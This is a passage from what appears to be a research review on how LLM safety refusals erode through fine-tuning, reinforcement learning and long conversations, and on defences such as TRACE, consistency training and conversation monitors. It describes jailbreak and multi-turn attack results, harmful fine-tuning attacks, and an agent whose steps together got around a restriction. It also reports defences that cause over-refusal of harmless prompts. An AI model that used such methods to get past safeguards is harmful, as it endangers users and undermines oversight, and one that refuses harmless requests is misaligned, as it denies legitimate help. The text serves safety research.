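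Later studies mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they disagree about why and how reliably. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of an old skill even though it changed the model's outputs more, which contradicts the proposed law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning tends to cause more forgetting, but one model trained that way beat the reinforcement-learning models on a difficult science test. That model's training examples came from a closely related model, so they were probably closer to what it would have written itself.

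Simplified mathematical models also give mixed results. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new behaviour as two bell curves. Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone reduces the weight of the old curve to zero, while reinforcement learning keeps it if the training target includes the old behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning's advantage can reverse when the original model has only one kind of behaviour. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models can forget how to solve some of their own training problems during reinforcement learning.

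These studies mainly concern abilities such as reasoning and general knowledge. Refusals might behave differently, since a model can lose them and keep those abilities. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested safety directly in Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where software can check the answers. They report that safety stayed the same or improved, unlike in models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

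| Further training | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Safety score fell from about 5 to below 1 |
| Preference training for helpfulness (Lu and colleagues) | OLMo-2-1B | Refusal rate fell by 24–32 points |
| Reinforcement learning on arithmetic (Lu and colleagues) | OLMo-2-1B | Refusal rate fell, but less after safety text |
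| Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code (Cho and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7 and 32 billion weights | Safety stayed the same or improved |
| Self-training (Liu and colleagues) | Three models, 1–4 billion weights | Refusal rate fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% |

Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that this kind of training need not reduce safety. Let s be the chance that a given type of reply is safe and g the chance that it earns the reward. For each prompt, the change in safety is at most

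|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If safe and unsafe replies are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. A mathematics reward should satisfy this condition for harmful requests, because no reply to them earns anything.

However, the proof assumes that training can find the best replies to each prompt separately. In a real model, the replies to all prompts depend on the same weights, so learning mathematics can change the replies to harmful requests that never appear in training. Refusals would be lost through this side effect, which the proof leaves out.

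The experimental comparison has limits too. Half of the reinforcement-learning models that Cho and colleagues list began as base models, which had no refusal training to lose. The supervised models in the comparison were existing reasoning models from other groups, so the two sets of models differed in training data as well as method.

The self-training results are harder to dismiss. All three models began with refusal rates above 95%, and at least one of the two methods used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as most of the models in Cho and colleagues' study. The self-trained models were smaller and generated their own problems, and either difference might explain why they lost refusals. Lu and colleagues also saw refusals fall after training only on finding greatest common divisors, even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Reinforcement learning may preserve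 general abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, but developers can't assume it will preserve refusals.

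## Whether lost refusals are erased or only suppressed

When further training makes a model stop refusing, most of what produced the refusals seems to remain in its weights. Fine-tuned models that answer harmful requests still have internal signals marking those requests as harmful, and a handful of examples is often enough to make them refuse again. This favours suppression over erasure, though less strongly than it may appear, because a model that never had refusal training could pass some of the same tests.

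Prompting is a simpler case because a conversation can't erase anything from the weights. The open question is whether refusals can return before the conversation ends.

### What would count as erasure

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful, and that detection has to trigger a refusal. Further training could destroy either step. If it erased refusals completely, the model would be as if it had never learned to refuse, so developers would need about as much data to retrain it as they did the first time. If it only suppressed them, both steps would still be in the weights, but something else would outweigh or block them.

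Researchers can look for the harm signal in the model's activity, try to restore refusals with a small intervention, or compare how much training it takes to reteach refusals with how much it took to teach them originally. For any of these tests, they need to know how a model without refusal training would perform.

Suhas Kotha and co-authors argued in 2023 that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt. A model may treat an old kind of prompt as an example of its new task, and so fail at something it can still do. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha et al. for the finding that a different prompt can restore the lost ability. On this view, a model fine-tuned to answer questions might treat a harmful request as another question to answer.

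### Reading harm from a fine-tuned model

The largest test of whether models still recognise harm is the November 2026 study *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly usually had this effect, while school mathematics and medical questions mostly did not.

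They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. For an activation h, a probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where w and b are numbers chosen so that harmful requests score above zero and harmless ones below. If activations had only two entries, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (3, 1) would score 4 and count as harmful, while (0, 1) would score −2 and count as harmless.

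Cao and colleagues trained their probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. A newly trained probe could succeed by finding the information in a new place, but an unchanged one works only if the information is still where it was. They measured how well a probe separates the two kinds of request by

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / typical spread of the scores

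and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's. A result of 1 means the separation is unchanged.

At the last token of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models. The probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 99.8% of the time, even in a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The results were very different at the last token before the reply.

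| Where the probe reads | Separation kept where refusals weakened | Separation kept where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the reply | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Last token before the reply, with a newly trained probe | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Just before the reply, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The more a model's harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained between the two (rank correlation −0.87). The harmful requests that a model answered had moved furthest. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, these requests scored about 0.39 just before the reply but 0.95 at the end of the request.

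The newly trained probe recovered only part of the separation. So some of the information had moved to where the old probe couldn't detect it, and some was no longer detectable with either linear probe.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a second probe that predicted fairly well whether a request was longer than average, which doesn't mean that models refuse requests because of their length. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about the harm signal either.

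The probes may also have detected style rather than harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and so differed in style as well as content. When the researchers used harmful requests from new collections, the probe at the end of the request detected only 27–51% of them at its usual threshold, even in the original models. In the fine-tuned models whose refusals had weakened, the ratio at that position fell to 0.84 on the new collections. Fine-tuning probably leaves harm recognition largely intact, but the near-perfect figures overstate how well the original models recognized harm.

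A bigger problem for the question of erasure is that researchers can also decode harmfulness from base models, as Cao and colleagues note. If fine-tuning had erased the effects of refusal training and left only the knowledge from pretraining, the probe at the end of the request would probably still work. Its success therefore shows that the model still represents harmfulness, but provides little evidence about whether the effects of refusal training were erased.

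The signal before the reply is weaker but more informative, because it is closer to the decision to refuse. Comparing it with the same signal in the base model would show how much of the remaining separation comes from refusal training.

### A broken route from recognition to refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on harmless data damages the route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. They gave copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra refusal training, on either 256 or 10,000 examples, until the attack success rate per request was 0% on a standard test. Fine-tuning the two Llama copies on 100 Alpaca examples raised that rate to 85.7% and 59.6%.

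Conflict between gradients explains only part of this loss. When the researchers chose 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, the rate for the copy with less refusal training was still 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples.

To see what had changed, they converted each layer's activations into scores for possible next words, as the model normally does only after its last layer. For each layer they calculated

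margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliant word

In the model with 10,000 refusal examples, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. This looks like suppression, since the model still produces a refusal signal but a stronger compliance signal outweighs it.

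Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the reply begins, a method called activation patching. They measured the effect as

effect = (margin after patching − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin)

so that 1 means full recovery. Patching the final layer gave 0.969, and the reverse patch made the safe model's margin negative. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

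That conclusion is too strong. Only a normalisation step and a conversion into word scores follow the final layer, so replacing that layer's output replaces nearly everything that determines the next word. The effect should therefore be close to 1 wherever in the network the damage occurred. The refusal's sensitivity to small weight changes rose 11.2-fold in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions, which is better evidence for late damage.

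Guo and colleagues also tried to restore refusals without changing any weights, by starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the copy with 256 refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with 10,000. They reason that a fixed phrase adds no safety knowledge, so the knowledge must have survived.

But Qi and colleagues found that base models also respond to a refusal opening, so the phrase's effect may come from pretraining. The two Llama copies received the same phrase, and the one with more refusal training recovered much more. This suggests that some of the extra training survived, though that copy had also lost less to begin with.

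### The cost of teaching refusal again

If refusals are still in the weights, reteaching them should take little training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A published attack that uses ten training examples had reduced the model's safety score from 100% to 0%. Training the model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals raised the score to about 99%. They contrast these ten examples with the 100,000 or more typically used in safety training, and call such reversible losses spurious forgetting.

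Later repairs needed even less data. In *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), one well-chosen refusal, repeated ten times in training, was enough to repair several open models. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. The table gives attack success rates per request.

| Model and damaging data | Original model | After damage | After repair | Refusal examples used |
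|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 harmful examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, 100 harmful examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 harmful examples (Zhang and colleagues) | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, database queries (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra refusal training, 100 Alpaca examples (Guo and colleagues) | 0.0% | 59.6–85.7% | 0.0% | 10 |

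The repairs barely affected the models' scores on their new tasks or on general knowledge, so the models probably had not learned to refuse everything. However, those tests don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Relearning refusal from a few examples is evidence of suppression only if the model needed many more to learn it the first time. Developers may use 100,000 examples to cover many subjects and borderline cases, but the first ten may produce most of the improvement on the blunt requests used in these tests. A fairer comparison would use the same ten refusals to train a model that follows instructions but has never learned to refuse. If that model also reached 99%, the quick recovery would show only that refusal is easy to teach.

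Some of Zhang and colleagues' results support this. All three open models in the table refused more after the repair than they had originally, and there is no obvious reason they would if the repair had merely uncovered the old training. The gradient from a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with the average gradient from the whole safety set, scoring 0.75–0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost any general refusal therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction, whether or not the model has learned to refuse before.

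Zheng and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test with facts. They trained a small model on invented biographies, then on questions about those people, then on questions about new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on the new ones. They then retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from early in the new task, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end.

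Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess someone else's, so the facts in the second half must have survived. But learning to refuse one request does help a model refuse others, so the same test is much less conclusive for refusals.

Two other findings suggest that refusal training leaves a lasting trace. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the improvement in predicting safety data survived reverse training. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) examined how a Llama model's error varies as its weights change. Fine-tuning altered this pattern by only 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general data. Neither result depends on how quickly a model relearns, but both cover very few models.

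### Hidden and eroded at the same time

Suppression and erasure can also happen together, as Palit and colleagues showed in October 2026 with another set of invented biographies. When they trained a model only on new facts, its recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on them, and then declined slowly and permanently.

They explain the collapse with a simplified memory model in which all facts share some common structure. Learning new facts then moves the activation h of every old fact in the same direction:

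rate of change of h ≈ −α × (average error gradient of the new facts)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the structure that facts have in common. Because the old facts move together, the differences between them survive, but the model's output now favours the new answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, a normalisation step makes this shift counterproductive, and training reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and those cause the lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

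Refusals might follow a similar pattern, with a shared shift that quickly suppresses them and slower changes that erase them. Cao and colleagues measured how harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, and this movement looks partly like a shared shift. But some requests moved much further than others, so a single correction might not move them all back.

The repair experiments give conflicting evidence on whether more damage makes refusals harder to restore. Guo and colleagues used 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000, which could mean that longer training erases more. But Zhang and colleagues needed only one safety example even after training on 1,000 harmful ones.

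### Recovery within a conversation

A new conversation restores refusals lost through prompting, provided that no stored memory carries over. It also removes improvements made through prompting. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers told chatbots what was harmful about answers they had just given. Four models that rarely refused requests acknowledged the harm in all 6,377 cases. When the researchers sent the original prompts again in new conversations, the same day and a week later, these models answered at least 99% of them as before.

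Restoring refusals within the same conversation is harder, because whatever weakened them is still in the context. Waiting for the user to ease off doesn't seem to be enough, judging by the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis ran.

Repeating the original request can help when other material has come between it and the answer. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that read images and can call tools, for example to zoom in. Using tools raised the share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The researchers then inserted the original request and image again just before the final answer, with no safety warning. Failures fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. If that is a relative reduction, it amounts to about 2.9 points, or about half of the increase from using tools.

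This is good evidence that a model can recover part of its caution without a new conversation. But the models were working on a single request, with no user pressing them and no earlier concessions in the context. A persistent user keeps repeating the request, so the model is less likely to have lost track of it.

When Li and colleagues inserted a refusal into the history of a multi-turn attack, it reduced compliance most if it came late or replaced the opening exchange. But they wrote the refusal themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how to make a model refuse again once it has stopped.

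There is little evidence on whether safety reminders help. In *Holographic Invariant Storage*, Scrivens (2026) reinserted a safety instruction during conversations with four small models, across 720 trials. Only the smallest model, with 2 billion weights, appeared to benefit, and the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065). A model with 7 billion weights was already so safe in these conversations that a reminder could hardly improve it.

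Reminders of ordinary goals have worked better. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models play customers with a goal, such as booking a flight, and measured how far their word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns usually reduced the divergence immediately, though it sometimes grew again. With reminders, the divergence for Llama-3.1-8B settled at 17.6 instead of 20.4. Refusals might respond to a reminder in the same way, or the model might need another reminder every few turns.

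Refusals sometimes return without any reminder. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models told to play a character were at first more willing to answer harmful requests than the same models without that instruction. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these requests, as the ordinary models did, presumably because the instruction lost influence. A long conversation can therefore weaken whatever suppresses refusals as well as the refusals themselves. In some of these conversations, though, the models also refused more harmless requests.

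A direct test would start with conversations in which a model has already stopped refusing. Researchers would add a safety reminder to one copy of each conversation and harmless text of the same length to another, then send both copies the same harmful requests over the next several turns. Even if the reminder worked, it would have to come early, because a later refusal can't take back guidance the model has already given, as *TAF-MED* points out.

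## Making refusals hold through a conversation

A developer who wants refusals to last can train the model to resist pressure, control what text reaches it, or have a separate system monitor the conversation. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best methods cut unsafe replies by more than half. Most of those tests used single prompts or conversations of only a few turns. Many of the methods also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

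### Returning to a refusal after a bad start

Ordinary refusal training mainly affects a reply's opening words, so a model that has started to help with a harmful request tends to continue. One remedy is to train on replies that start to comply and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues made such examples by starting the refusal at a random point in a harmful answer.

Training a model to refuse from random depths in a reply can miss the places where it most needs training. Lyu and colleagues propose searching for the partial reply from which the current model most strongly favours harmful text over a refusal. Their method adjusts the weights so that the model returns to refusing from there, then repeats the search because the worst place may have moved. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* directs extra training at the parts of a reply where ordinary refusal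 training is incomplete. In one comparison of 384 replies, this extra training reduced the harmful share from 96.1% to 16.4%.

Models that reason before they answer can also go wrong in their reasoning. According to *Self-ReSET* (2026), fine-tuning on fixed examples of recovery has limited effect, because an expert's recovery doesn't look much like the model's own reasoning. Reinforcement learning works better, and *Self-ReSET* applies it to the model's own unsafe reasoning.

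*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains a model to delete its mistakes. When a second model monitoring the output detects a problem, the first model issues a command to back up a certain number of tokens and rewrites the passage. This could matter more in a conversation than in a single reply, because a harmful passage that stays in the context makes further compliance more likely, even if a refusal follows it.

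All of these methods work within a single reply. They should help when a model starts to comply with a request it should refuse late in a conversation, but they don't address the pressure that led it to comply.

### Training for conversations

The most direct approach is to train on whole dialogues in which the harmful request comes late. *ShallowDefend* (2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on safe replies, preference training, and reinforcement learning with rewards from a harm classifier. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) used reinforcement learning on conversations with images. Its reward took account of the turn and scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The attack success rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 48.9% to 28.1% on a multi-turn test.

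The reinforcement learning worked better when the researchers first taught the model a refusal template. But this may make the refusals less durable, since Huang and colleagues found that models trained on narrow refusals lose them faster in later fine-tuning.

Training dialogues cover only the kinds of pressure that someone thought to include. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, therefore trained on 400 single requests, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one, and used conversations only for testing. They reasoned that many different conversations lead to similar harmful answers, so a model that has become less likely to give those answers should be safer in all of them. They prove that this works under certain conditions:

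expected unsafe replies ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] · B + L

B is the risk the original model would pose in the trained model's conversations, and ρ is the share of that risk that the training examples cover. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe words in those examples. ε measures how much a conversation can change the probability of such words compared with a single request, and L is any new risk outside the covered share.

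If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 3, ε is 0.5 and L is zero, the limit is 31% of B. But if conversations are persuasive enough to raise ε to 1.5, the limit rises to B and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The Bayesian account similarly implies that enough evidence in the context can outweigh any fixed amount of suppression.

TRACE also changes which words the training emphasises. It compares the probability of each token in a safe reply with the probability from a copy of the model that has lost its refusal direction:

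rⱼ = log p_original(token j) − log p_copy(token j)

A large rⱼ means the token depends heavily on the refusal direction. Each token also receives credit for the ones that follow it, through Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁. For example, if a reply is only "I cannot", with r at 1.2 for "I" and 2 for "cannot", and λ is 0.5, then G is 2 for "cannot" and 2.2 for "I", so training puts more weight on the word that opens the refusal. For the harmful replies, TRACE picks up to ten positions and tries to make both the harmful token and its most likely substitutes less probable.

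Li and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 27 billion weights against seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to the model's replies. After TRACE training, attacks succeeded in an average of 29.0% of conversations, compared with 51.9% for the best rival method on each model. TRACE lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 59.9% to 27.1%. Five of the seven rival methods made that model less safe in conversation, despite using the same 400 training examples. One attack still succeeded in an average of 54% of conversations against TRACE-trained models.

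Some of the published numbers look wrong. The figures for the original Llama-3.1-8B and the original Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to two decimal places on all seven attacks, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. Several results for rival methods also repeat from one model to another. TRACE's lead is large enough that a few mistakes like these would not erase it, but someone should repeat the comparison. The results are per conversation, so they don't show at which turn a model stopped refusing.

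TRACE also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more harmless requests. Its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. Its scores on two tests of general ability fell by about one point each.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions as a run grew longer, and training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, though the company published no figures. The instructions included limits set by users, so this is only indirect evidence about refusing harmful requests.

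### Reasoning about the rules first

Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version with two models. The stronger model receives a request and the rules for that category of request, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The weaker model learns to reproduce both.

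This could suit long conversations well, because the model can reason about where the exchange is heading before it starts its reply. Cisco tests by Conley and Chang offer some support, since multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about half as often with its reasoning mode on. However, that result comes from one model, and turning on reasoning may have changed more than how the model uses safety rules.

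A model can reason well about a request and still fail to refuse it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several reasoning models keep a strong tendency to refuse through the early part of their reasoning, then lose it sharply just before the answer. *ShallowDefend* has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. Assessment without that commitment gave little of the protection. These tests used attacks with a fixed script, so it is still unknown how well the method works against a user who adapts.

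Refusing a request is harder still when it never appears in one place. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful goal through a long text, so the model had to work out the goal. SafePATH and STAR-1, two kinds of safety training for reasoning models, achieved perfect scores when the harmful request was explicit but were less reliable when the model had to infer it.

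SafePATH and STAR-1 both made the model refuse far more harmless prompts. Its refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% after SafePATH and to 36.4% after STAR-1. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a STAR-1 model refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". Reasoning also makes every reply slower and more expensive. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) weighs this drawback against the alternatives and finds that a model given one form of preference training avoids the extra reasoning but refuses 31.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

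### The same answer with and without pressure

If a model refuses a plain request but complies when the user adds some persuasion, its own refusal can serve as the training example. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, put harmful requests into several disguised forms and kept the cases where the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one. This gave them 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They then fine-tuned each model to give its original refusal to the disguised request, by minimising

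loss = −Σ log p(y | disguised prompt; θ)

where y is the model's reply to the plain prompt before training. A second version matched the model's activations instead of its words. It minimised the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts over the text they shared at the end.

Matching replies cut the per-prompt success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. Averaged over two tests, the rate was 5.7% after matching replies and 38.1% after matching activations. Matching replies also made the model refuse more harmless prompts, 24.5% compared with 11.7%. Irpan and colleagues measured this on only 191 prompts, all chosen because they look harmful, and expect that adding examples of such prompts with proper answers would reduce these refusals.

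The experiments used single prompts, but the idea extends to conversations. The plain version would be a request in an empty conversation, and the pressured version would be the same request after a long argument or a series of concessions. A researcher could measure the remaining effect of pressure by adapting a score from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which is the rate at which a model gives a certain answer under pressure minus the rate without it. A model that complied 60% of the time under pressure and 15% without it would score 45 points, and the 15% would count as a separate fault.

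Consistency training can't remove that separate fault, since it only spreads the behaviour a model already has. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that this training can worsen existing misalignment. It also reports that researchers have used the training to reduce drift from the model's usual character. Activation capping limits that drift without retraining.

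A model that learned to ignore everything earlier in a conversation would also be dangerous. If someone has mentioned wanting to die, that may change the right answer to a later question about medication. Developers therefore have to train the model to resist persuasion while still responding to warning signs.

### OpenAI's May 2026 update

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI on 14 May 2026, describes training ChatGPT to use earlier turns when it judges a later request. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. With advice from mental health experts, OpenAI changed its policies and training so that ChatGPT would recognise signs of danger as they emerge, then refuse harmful details, calm the situation or suggest something safer.

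Warning signs can also be spread over separate chats, which the model would normally not process together. OpenAI therefore has a model trained for safety reasoning write safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and says they are not a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should use it.

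| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself, on conversations it designed to be difficult, and it gives no baselines. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the figures are relative increases, the starting rate was at most 67%, since a higher rate would pass 100% when increased by half. ChatGPT would then have been failing in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm tests. If the figures are percentage points, it had been failing in at least half. These rates apply only to the test cases and are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use.

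OpenAI also doesn't say how many turns a "long" conversation had. Still, the results are among the few that measure a remedy in long conversations, and they support the company's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken there.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a note can affect later conversations. Filtering stored memory is also difficult because a note can be harmful without looking suspicious.

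OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and replies written without them. This is reassuring about most conversations, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT now treats a novelist or a nurse who asks about suicide for good reasons. OpenAI may later extend the approach to biology and cybersecurity, where many legitimate users ask questions that resemble dangerous ones.

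### Classifiers that read the conversation

A separate model can check user messages for risk without any change to the main model's weights. In the patient-safety experiments, Sheoran and Hao had a copy of GPT-4.1-mini classify each user message, using the conversation so far, as benign or as one of five kinds of medical risk. If it chose a risk, the software added a warning to the message, naming the risk and the expected behaviour. The main model then read the message and wrote its own reply.

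With the warnings, unsafe replies at the fourth turn fell from 78.8% to 26.6%. The warnings were less effective at the second turn, where 46.1% of replies were still unsafe. The classifier became much less accurate under pressure, and by the fourth turn it put only 48.5% of messages in the right category. But it usually confused one risk with another, and mistook only 1–7% of messages for harmless ones. A warning about the wrong risk apparently still reduced unsafe replies.

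The classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. Sheoran and Hao consider that unacceptable for clinical use and say nearly half of safe patient queries would set it off. That is probably too pessimistic, because the 100 prompts came from XSTest, whose prompts are written to resemble harmful requests, and most patients' questions don't resemble them. A false alarm also only adds a warning, so the model may answer anyway. When Claude Sonnet was the classifier, it flagged 16 of the 100 and missed fewer harmful prompts, but Sheoran and Hao didn't test its effect on the conversations.

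Even a much better classifier would often interrupt long, harmless conversations if it checked every message. With a 1% false alarm rate per message and independent errors, it would have about a 40% chance of interrupting a harmless conversation at least once in 50 messages.

*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) estimates the user's intentions instead of sorting messages. At every turn, the model writes several guesses about those intentions, based on the whole conversation. A small trained scorer rates each guess by how well the conversation is likely to go if the model acts on it. The system then picks a guess at random, favouring those with higher scores. If two guesses scored 2 and 1, it would pick the first 73% of the time. The model then replies as if the chosen guess were correct.

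The scorer learns from a reward with two parts, one for a safe reply and one for helping a user who means no harm, so a model that refused everything would lose the second part. Belaire and colleagues report that their method defends better than strong existing methods and is competitive on helpfulness. It also works with commercial models because it requires only their text, but it adds computation at every turn.

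OpenAI gave its long-running model a monitor that follows the whole course of its work, because checks on single actions had missed cases in which each step looked acceptable but the steps together got around a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor.

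Outer checks can also hide a weakness in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how independent testers gave an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra requests related to biological misuse. The model rarely refused when the outer classifiers were off but refused every time with the full safeguards on, so a test of the finished product would not have revealed the weakness. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

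### Starting afresh or stopping

The simplest way to remove a conversation's influence is to clear its history, but a skilled user can still get past the model's refusals. Most of the multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B described earlier still worked when the researchers deleted the history between turns.

Clearing the context also removes whatever the user wanted to continue, such as half-finished work, and any earlier signs of distress. OpenAI's safety summaries suggest a compromise: software could start a new context and carry over the facts that call for caution, but not the model's concessions. The software would have to write the summary carefully, because notes can turn a concession into a general rule.

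A system can also stop the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end a chat in extreme cases where a user persists with harmful or abusive messages, though the user can start another chat immediately. OpenAI can go further and close the account. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated systems flag possible violations, and trained reviewers then look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. It may also ban the person's other accounts, and users can appeal.

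Stopping the conversation is the only one of these remedies that limits how many attempts a persistent user gets. It is also the worst response to a false alarm, especially when the user is in crisis.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

Another way to judge safeguards is to measure how long an expert needs to get past them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, getting past the safeguards took about 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier.

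In a talk, AISI's Xander Davies described the improvement as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, stressed that protection is uneven. Getting a model to help with biological misuse took about 5 hours of effort, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models with open weights were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation. Davies credits the gains to companies' engineering work on safeguards.

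In more recent cybersecurity testing, AISI took six hours to develop a technique that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious request in the test, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. AISI again succeeded in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, sometimes within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card.

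Other testers have found large differences between companies. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

A few hours of an expert's time is a real obstacle for most people but a small one for a determined group, which can reuse a universal technique once it has one. These figures also measure the whole system, including its classifiers, so they don't show whether the model's own refusals are any more reliable at the fiftieth turn than before.

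### The price in harmless refusals

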